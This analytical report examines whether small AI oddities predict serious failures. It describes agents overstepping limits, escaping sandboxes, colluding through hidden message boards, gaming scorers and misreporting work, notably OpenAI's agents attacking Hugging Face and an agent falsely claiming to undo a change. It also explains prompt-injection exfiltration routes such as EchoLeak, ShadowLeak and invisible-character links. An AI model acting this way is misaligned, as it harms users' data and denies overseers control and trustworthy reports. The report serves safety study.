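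Repairing glitch tokens is harder than finding them. When Tang and colleagues deleted the tokenizer rules that create glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, they fixed 37% of those tokens but broke nearly 10% of the normal ones, so the total number of faulty tokens rose. Their own method keeps the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token, whenever it appears, with normal tokens that spell the same string. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones.

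Tang and colleagues also cite earlier research that links glitch tokens to unsafe answers and worse instruction-following. Researchers would have to compare a model's answers to the same harmful requests with and without such a token to find out how much it helps an attacker.

### From joke replies to private email

In 2022, Twitter users discovered that an automated account run by a language model would follow instructions in the messages it was answering, and got it to post joke replies. The account could do little except post, so the likely harm was embarrassment. But the trick exposed a general weakness of language models, which do not reliably separate their operator's instructions from the text they are supposed to process.

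Companies then connected models to email, files and the web. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's documents and messages. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes it as the first real-world exploit of this kind to require no click from the user.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for the model. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, collected other data it could access, and put that data into a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and reported no known use against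 customers.

The joke replies and EchoLeak share the same weakness, and the harm grew because the model had access to more. Someone triaging reports in 2022 by damage alone would have had good reason to close this one. To see the danger, they would have had to ask what the same failure could do in a model with access to private email.

Researchers recognised the danger sooner than the delay of about three years suggests. *Not what you've signed up for*, which *EchoLeak* cites, described attacks through retrieved text in 2023. Security researchers knew the general method well by the time Aim Security found the flaw in Copilot.

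### Images, links and invisible characters

An attacker who gets a model to read private data still needs a way to get the data out, and ordinary display features can provide one. When a chat window shows an image stored on another server, it sends that server a request, and the address in the request can include the private data. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. Some characters are invisible on screen, so a link can contain data that the user never sees.

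*Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined several of these features. Instructions in a phishing email made the model search the user's inbox and display a link with the results hidden in invisible characters. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. The flaw became known in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

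Each part looks minor by itself. A report that a chat window displays external images or removes nothing from its links could easily get low priority, especially where bug-bounty rules pay only for demonstrated harm. These flaws become dangerous when the same product also reads untrusted messages and has access to private ones.

EchoLeak affected the same product a year later and did not need a click, so the 2024 repair had not removed the general weakness. A vendor can also block the route by which data leaves without repairing the model. Amazon responded to a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, by stopping the product from displaying links.

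Blocking links in the chat window does not help if the model can contact the attacker's server itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email could make the research agent find private messages and send them out while browsing the web. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have shown nothing odd, and a company that relied on staff to report strange behaviour could have missed the attack completely. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June and fixed it in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

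### Strange outputs with ordinary causes

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began writing gibberish. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to a change meant to improve the service. On some processor configurations, the software running the model made calculation errors when choosing tokens. According to its log, OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after opening its investigation and reported normal service about seven and a half hours later.

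The gibberish came from a temporary fault in the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers. It may have looked more alarming than the repeated-word drift, but its strangeness was little indication of whether an attacker could use it.

Serving faults can also last much longer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates one of three overlapping faults in its Claude models from 5 August to 4 September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this fault was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted other outputs, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code. The third was a previously dormant fault in a compiler, a program that translates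 code for the processors, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for nearly two weeks.

Users noticed problems caused by three faults that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Willison (2025), in the blog post *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that the tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations where something had gone wrong. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not indicate a single cause.

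A similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026 in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three product changes. One was supposed to discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. When they later gave the relevant code to Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

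Neither company reported that anyone had exploited these faults, but serving faults can be harmful. For example, a routing error that sent one customer's answers to another would be a serious leak.

### The cases by cause

The table sorts the cases by where the cause lay. The delay runs from the first recorded oddity to the first serious result.

| Oddity | First recorded | Cause | Most serious known result | Delay |
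|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT drifts when repeating a word | July 2023 | Model | Researchers extracted training data | At most 50 days |
| Models cannot repeat certain tokens | January 2023 | Model and its tokenizer | No attack reported, only a link to unsafe answers | None |
| ChatGPT overuses "goblin" | November 2025 | Model | None reported | None |
| A Twitter bot posts joke replies | 2022 | Model, made worse by the software around it | Researchers showed that Copilot could leak private data | About three years |
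| Chat windows display links with invisible characters | By February 2024 | Surrounding software | A demonstrated leak of email from Copilot | Unknown |
| Claude Code becomes forgetful | March 2026 | Surrounding software | None reported | None |
| ChatGPT writes gibberish | February 2024 | Serving | None reported | None |
| Claude's answers deteriorate | August 2025 | Serving | None reported | None |

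Three of these eight oddities led to a demonstrated leak, but that fraction can't be used to estimate how often oddities in general lead to leaks, because selection bias affects the whole table. Researchers publish when an oddity turns into an exploit, and companies tend to write detailed explanations when many customers have complained. The rows also overlap, since the joke replies and the Copilot email leak both depend on a model following instructions in someone else's text.

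The delays are no more reliable, because someone may have seen an oddity long before the first published report. Entries of "none reported" can also change. The joke replies would have had that entry in 2022, but no longer do. The serious results all came from researchers, so the table doesn't show how quickly criminals would have found the same flaws.

Even a few well-traced cases show that a silly-looking failure can lead to a real exploit, as the repeated-word drift did, and that a dramatic failure can have a mundane cause, as in the serving faults. The cases also suggest that whether a failure is exploitable may depend largely on what an attacker can control, as with crashes in ordinary software. In all three cases that led to a leak, an outsider could cause the odd behaviour on purpose, for example with a repeated word or a hidden instruction, whereas users could not control when a server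 would miscalculate. Control is not enough by itself, since anyone can type a glitch token and no comparable leak has resulted. A fair test of this hypothesis would need new oddities whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

### How people choose what to pursue

An oddity can also remain unexplained because nobody with the right skills takes an interest in it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, examined why people attack language models, what they hope to achieve and which techniques they use. Formal red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, barely existed for language models at the time, so the researchers interviewed people in various jobs. They drew their categories, and even the label "red teaming", from the interviews.

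Interviews like these can show how attackers think, but not how many oddities people saw and forgot. The histories suggest that people follow up the oddities they are already equipped to examine. Rumbelow and Watkins were studying embeddings when they came across the strange strings. They searched the web for the strings, found nothing useful and asked ChatGPT about them out of curiosity. The people who saw ChatGPT drift in August 2023 had much the same evidence as Nasr and colleagues, but lacked the nine terabytes of text to compare it with.

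Developers make the same kind of choice. When users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use had risen sharply, but the number of mentions didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI left the matter for several months.

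The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks, and found that the "Nerdy" reward favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. GPT-5.5 had started training by then and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. If the reward had taught the models something an attacker could use, GPT-5.5 would have learned that too before OpenAI found the cause.

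## What monitoring and incident collections show

Counts of failures in everyday use could provide a fairer test than published case histories. If minor and serious failures rise and fall together, a developer can treat a rise in minor failures, which are more common, as a warning of serious ones. Safety managers in factories and mines have relied on this idea for most of a century, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly there than in AI.

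### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and argued that large and small accidents generally have the same causes. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

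Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, sets out the objections to Heinrich's figures. Nobody can check them, because the original data are unavailable and the definitions of "major" and "minor" are unclear. Later studies found different ratios of minor to major injuries, 10 to 1 in a 1969 study and 19 to 1 in a 1972 study. Ratios vary even more between industries. In British figures published in 1994, food manufacturers had 48 accidents without injury for every reportable injury, while construction firms had 3,569.

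Even a constant ratio of minor to fatal injuries would be weak evidence that one predicts the other. If one firm had all the paper cuts and another had all the fatal falls, their combined records would still give a ratio, but counting paper cuts would not help find the firm with the deaths. Rebbitt also cites research on construction by Mendeloff and Burns, which found that low injury rates went with high death rates. Under-reporting could explain this, since a firm can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a death.

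### A test on American mines

A better test is whether workplaces with more minor accidents are more likely to have deaths later. Yorio and Moore (2018) ran this test on 27,446 American mines in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, using records from 2000 to 2012. Mines must report certain dangerous events, including explosions, unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, to a federal regulator even if nobody gets hurt. For each mine, the researchers tested whether the incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

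The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death in the following year. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Considered alone | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
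| Lesser reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Dangerous event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicted deaths when considered alone, in large part because mines where people work more hours tend to have more accidents of every kind. After adjustment for mine size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Disabling injuries and near misses (dangerous events without injury) still did, although each extra near miss raised the odds of a death by only 2%.

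Near misses were a better guide to later deaths than injuries were. Mines that had a death the following year had nearly seven times as many near misses per hour worked as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries that led to lost working days. About three quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of the roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that near misses were the better guide because such events share causes with fatal accidents more often than ordinary injuries do.

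Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore defined severity. With the regulator's categories, the order was partly wrong, because lesser injuries predicted deaths better than injuries that cost working days. The order was right when they grouped the mines by total working days lost. After adjustment for hours worked, the odds of a death were 2.7 times as high at mines that had lost more than 100 days as at mines that had lost none. The odds were no higher at mines that had lost 16 or fewer. However, the researchers tried several cut-offs and kept the ones that separated the groups clearly, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

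The same two checks apply to AI. A count of minor failures means little without a measure of how much the model is used. The count is more likely to be informative if the minor failure is a near miss for the serious one, as a roof fall in an empty tunnel is a near miss for a fatal one.

### What OpenAI sees in its own logs

OpenAI has searched for failures in ChatGPT by looking for users who become upset, a method described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Language models read past conversations from users whose settings allow it, pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse, and look for anything ChatGPT did that might have caused the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

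The judges reviewed millions of conversations, but Sheahan gives no sample size, margin of error or base rate for this comparison. The missing base rate matters most, because if only 1% of other conversations contain a violation, the signal's precision is about 2%. The judges may also have found violations more easily when an annoyed user pointed them out, which would make the signal look stronger than it is.

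Most of the violations Sheahan describes give an attacker nothing obvious to use. For example, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same question, promised to work in the background when it could not, and answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows.

A user's worsening mood is also a poor sign of a successful attack, because an attacker who gets what they want has no reason to be annoyed. In one conversation, ChatGPT guaranteed that its prompts would get past another service's content filter. The judges flagged it because the prompts failed and the user became frustrated. If the prompts had worked, the conversation might not have been flagged. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. Sheahan calls this one "a fortunate catch", because the judges flagged it when the pleading in the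 message looked like the user's own distress.

The judges also grade each problem from 0 to 7. OpenAI could use these grades to check whether models or subjects with many mild violations also have more severe ones. Sheahan reports only how well the grades matched those of human experts, with newer judges matching them better. Problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic, so the judges probably have lower precision in everyday use.

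OpenAI also monitors the coding agents it uses internally. According to figures the company released early in 2026, reported by the trade news site SecurityBrief, its monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert. No real conversations triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its operators.

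OpenAI saw a thousand lesser alerts and no serious ones, but this is weak evidence that the lesser ones are harmless, because many came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour as a test. If only 200 came from ordinary work, and one such alert in 300 led to a case at the highest level, OpenAI would still have about an even chance of seeing none.

The count of zero also depends on what share of real cases the monitor catches. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. The figures cover internal coding work, so they leave out activities such as the cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

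### Collections of public incidents

Outside researchers rarely have access to such logs, so most collect incidents that have become public. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from a public database, news sites and social media. It kept 68 conversations in which enough of the exchange was public and a text chatbot's behaviour could harm the company running it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures.

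In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for lesser behaviour that might lead to it. They collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and another scored the rest from 0 to 9. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

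The fourth collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains fewer cases but describes them in more detail. It covers 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compiled the collection for a report published in May 2026. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

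| Collection | Incidents | Severity or grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot failures | 68 | 69% led to no change in the product, 19% to a repair and 12% to a shutdown |
| GitHub reports | 547 | 326 (60%) rated high or critical |
| Posts on X | 698 | 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8 |
| Agent incidents | 44 | 25 involved both overreach and deception, and five could have fooled the user on closer review |

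The posts on X roughly fit Heinrich's triangle, with more minor incidents than serious ones, while the GitHub reports show the reverse. Much of the difference comes from how incidents entered each collection. People are more likely to file a report when an agent has deleted their work than when it has misnamed a variable, and Al Hasan and Biswas removed ordinary bugs that had no effect on operations. A lower threshold for inclusion would have added minor failures and might have reversed the GitHub pattern, even with no change in how the agents behaved.

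Some events are more likely than others to enter the public record, for reasons that have little to do with risk. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that companies keep some incidents private, and advise against treating their 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark. Many X users work in technology, so posts there probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent uses in hospitals or schools. Anthropic's reports on its own models were the source of 21 of METR's 44 cases, which may be because Anthropic publishes a lot rather than because its models behave unusually badly.

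Reports of covert behaviour have a further bias, similar to the problem of the satisfied attacker. Users can post a screenshot of an agent lying only if they catch the lie, so the deceptions posted on X are mostly ones that eventually failed. Nobody can tell from these posts how many others succeeded.

### What the grades measure

The word "severity" has a different meaning in each collection, and none of the meanings is quite "exploitable".

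Le Jeune and colleagues grade incidents by the harm to the company that runs the chatbot, so an incident can count as highly severe because major international media covered it. One example is a factual error by Google's Bard chatbot in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Chatbots made mistakes of this kind every day. The collection would not include a serious leak that nobody heard about.

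In their collection, users subverted the chatbot, for example by prompt injection, in only about 10% of incidents, but these incidents more often had medium or high impact. Incidents in which the chatbot lost track of the conversation were about as common and usually did little damage. This fits the idea that the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures, but the collection is small, so 10% of it is only a few incidents.

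The scores for the posts on X mainly measure how strong the evidence is, and they don't rank incidents by harm. A score of 5 means the post clearly shows suspicious behaviour but is partial, minor or open to some doubt. Higher scores also require the behaviour to be more serious or strategic. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers on 52 test posts slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other, so the scores may be consistent.

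In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected code it had offered. A coding agent that deleted an entire live system containing two and a half years of students' work scored lower. Another agent, managing a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it and asked for only a tiny fraction of that amount. This is the closest of the three to an exploit, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that such damaging failures may be due to poor understanding rather than scheming. In their data, the behaviour that looks most like scheming is often not the behaviour that does the most damage.

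METR's grading is closer to what a forecaster would need. It covers overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the task, through getting past routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. An agent that cheats on a harmless test can therefore get a high grade if it hides the cheating well. Grading failures by which controls failed might also have drawn attention to the joke replies on Twitter in 2022.

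None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had used it. But METR relied mostly on public reports and says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

The cases may also share a cause. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. If the same tendency produces both faked test results and break-ins, the faked results could be near misses in the mining sense. METR's collection doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare agents that often fake results with agents that rarely do.

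### A fivefold rise in five months

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. General interest does not seem to explain the increase, because over the same period the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

They argue that a rising rate of minor incidents could give early warning of serious ones, as reports of near misses do in aviation. But a raw count can mislead, as the mining data show. During those five months, several companies released more capable agents, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, came out. If people used agents five times as much in March as in October, the number of incidents per hour of use would not have changed. The researchers acknowledge this and add that users may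 have become better at posting evidence.

Even if greater use explains the rise, the larger number of incidents may matter to anyone who has to deal with them. But the rise can't show that agents have become more likely to misbehave. It also doesn't show whether serious incidents followed the minor ones. Only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or more, too few to compare month by month with any confidence, and those scores measure evidence as much as harm.

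### The missing records

A fair test would have to count small failures that led to nothing, but the filters that make these collections useful also remove those failures. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and kept the 18 it considered most interesting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which keeps false alarms out of the count but also discards many anomalies.

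Researchers also lack records that follow a single flaw over time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged different posts about the same event, but did not try to link different events with the same cause. Their data include an agent that found another way to delete files after being blocked from deleting them, and agents that destroyed live databases. It is unknown whether the same tendency caused both.

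Some of the GitHub reports describe a chain of failures within one task. In one, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Ignoring the instruction was a true precursor, since it caused the breakdown. But the report doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions without breaking anything.

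After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations. They would rerun the models, search the training data for similar incidents and try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. These investigations could supply the missing histories of individual flaws. But starting from the worst incidents creates the same selection bias as studying only lost space shuttles. The log would therefore also have to include small failures, most of which are too minor for any official report.

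A developer with such a log could use the mining study's method. For each model and product, it would count ignored instructions, false claims of success and other minor failures in one month, divide each count by the amount of use, and check which of these rates predicted serious failures the next month. The main obstacle is the shortage of serious failures. Yorio and Moore had 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, while OpenAI's monitor recorded no cases at its highest level in five months. Until developers pool their records, each would probably have to predict moderate alerts that staff had confirmed as real instead.

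## The OpenAI agents of May to July 2026

For one incident, we have much of the history that the public collections lack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next month, OpenAI published a technical report that traces the agents' misconduct back to the spring, when the first signs were a stray file and a few notes. OpenAI published a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day.

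OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers supposed to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Many of these agents had no internet access, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network that could reach the internet. Many agents shared a login to Artifactory and could leave files there that other agents could read.

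### Ten weeks of signals

The table lists the main events in OpenAI's account. "Nobody known" means that OpenAI mentions no one who noticed at the time.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get out through Artifactory, fails, and leaves a stray file | Nobody known | None |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file, and others find such notes and add their own | Nobody known | None |
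| Late May | Agents use the notes as a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the internal network | On-call responders, who trace it to an evaluation | The evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocks Artifactory out | Incident responders, who find that agents had taken control of it | Close the known holes, rebuild, and resume evaluations |
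| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody known | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Lock the agents out, and disclose the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of logins at OpenAI | OpenAI's responders | Stop the evaluations |

The agent of 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a message in Artifactory in case some other agent had it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

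On 13 May, an agent that did have internet access looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using a login token that a user had left exposed online. Hugging Face was also the target of the break-in two months later.

The starting date is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in early August, which dated the first stray file to 8 May. The technical report, published three weeks later, also lists a file that agents wrote on 20 April. The date of the first known signal can move back further as investigators find earlier files.

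OpenAI does not say how the team that saw the message board in late May interpreted it. The responders on 27 June recognised the board and correctly traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-writing tasks. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

The explanation given on 27 June, that the traffic came from a test of hacking ability, was correct, which may be why it reassured people. Such a test is expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. But the explanation did not establish that the agents were staying inside the test. They had taken administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, and responders found this only on 5 July, after the outage.

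A thorough investigation came only after a crash. The crash exposed a vulnerability, and OpenAI then responded as a software team should, by taking the service offline, revoking the agents' logins, blocking the vulnerable routes and telling the manufacturer. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet early the next day.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the breach.

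The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. The security tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool.

Those five and a half hours were too long, but OpenAI had plenty of time to act on the earlier signals. The break-in at Hugging Face began 64 days after the stray file of 8 May, about 46 days after the late-May observation, 14 days after the network alert and six days after responders found that agents had controlled Artifactory. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reads the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

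### What the outside inquiry found

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, running with reduced safeguards.

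An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to learn how to fool it and hoped that data at Hugging Face would help. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their flags.

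Someone who had read the notes in May would have struggled to forecast the July attack. The July agents already had their answers, and attacked another company mainly to find out how to hide where the answers came from. A request for a missing file suggests instead that an agent might steal an answer.

The inquiry comes close to measuring the rate a forecaster wants, which is how often agents with a lesser lapse went on to a serious one. About 58% of the agents that used the board joined the attack, as did over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was under way.

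For forecasting, however, the attack is closer to one event than to 700, because the agents' actions were not independent. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. If that agent had failed, the same 1,200 agents might have produced no serious breach. The inquiry's data also include only agents that used the board, so they give no rate for the tens of thousands of others in the same experiments.

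OpenAI set the inquiry's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days on site. They did not examine the events in training, how the behaviour arose, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. These questions matter most for judging whether the signals in May predicted the breach in July. The investigators saw one transcript from 26 June, in which the first agent known to have taken control of Artifactory also came across a message board. The public has only OpenAI's own account of anything earlier.

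Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had taken part in the attack. The copies also made mistakes, some of which the team did not catch for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked, although the fakes that the team noticed were small tests.

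Critics objected to the terms of the inquiry. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. In the inquiry's favour, METR took no payment, OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the investigators say they noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

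### The German wiki

In September a second message board became publicly known. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had used it to share answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding what they did. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages, signed with 3,700 different names. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI.

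The dates overlap with those of the Artifactory board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives this sequence:

- On 11 May, agents posted test links on a wiki's practice page.
- On 24 May, they began leaving lists of links on DseWiki.
- On 2 June, a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam.
- From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.
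- On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning in ZZZ.
- On 22 June, the activity stopped, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

The first person known to have seen the posts therefore could not tell what they were. A page of unexplained links would look like spam to a volunteer running a quiet website.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. The researchers noticed visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that its staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI stopped one unauthorised message board only days before on-call staff let another continue. Sources told Seetharaman and Satter only that officials had learned of the episode some weeks before September. Four people also told them that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance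 inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

OpenAI confirmed the episode after the report appeared and described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. It says the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. These agents seem to have been doing timed web research, not hacking tests, so the behaviour was not confined to models told to attack something.

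There may be many more such boards. Nolan (2026) reports further sites in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A researcher told Reuters that all the estimates were incomplete and that "we have no idea how much is out there."

### Did the same weakness cause both?

OpenAI accidentally tested whether repairing the small failure would also prevent the serious one. When it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it erased the agents' messages and closed the holes it knew about. The day after evaluations resumed, agents were communicating through Artifactory again by a different method, and the agent that founded the main board did not know about earlier boards. The July attack therefore did not depend on the old messages, and the rebuild had not removed whatever led agents to write them.

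Training may be part of the cause. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board existed. Willison dates the start of its training to 11 June and says that it could benefit from messages left by earlier models. OpenAI's later review of the training runs found the same progression elsewhere. One agent would leave a note in a shared place, often as a reminder to itself, and others would find it, conclude that they were not alone and start to collaborate. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

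The review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both increased over the training runs that led to the model. Some of this behaviour earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites.

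OpenAI found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the total would have missed the rise. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of serious failures that rely on counting small ones.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues for a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI put agents trained to find weaknesses into a badly isolated environment. Every agent could reach a shared service connected to the internet. The agents didn't need to hack anything to get a message board, because any store that many users can read from and write to already works as one. On this view, engineers have known about such mistakes for decades, and the agents' behaviour resulted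 partly from where OpenAI had put them.

The stray file was still informative, because it showed that an agent could write where others could read. Separate storage for each agent would have removed that particular board. But the file would then have been a sign of a problem with the environment rather than the model, much as a crash can be a sign of a missing length check.

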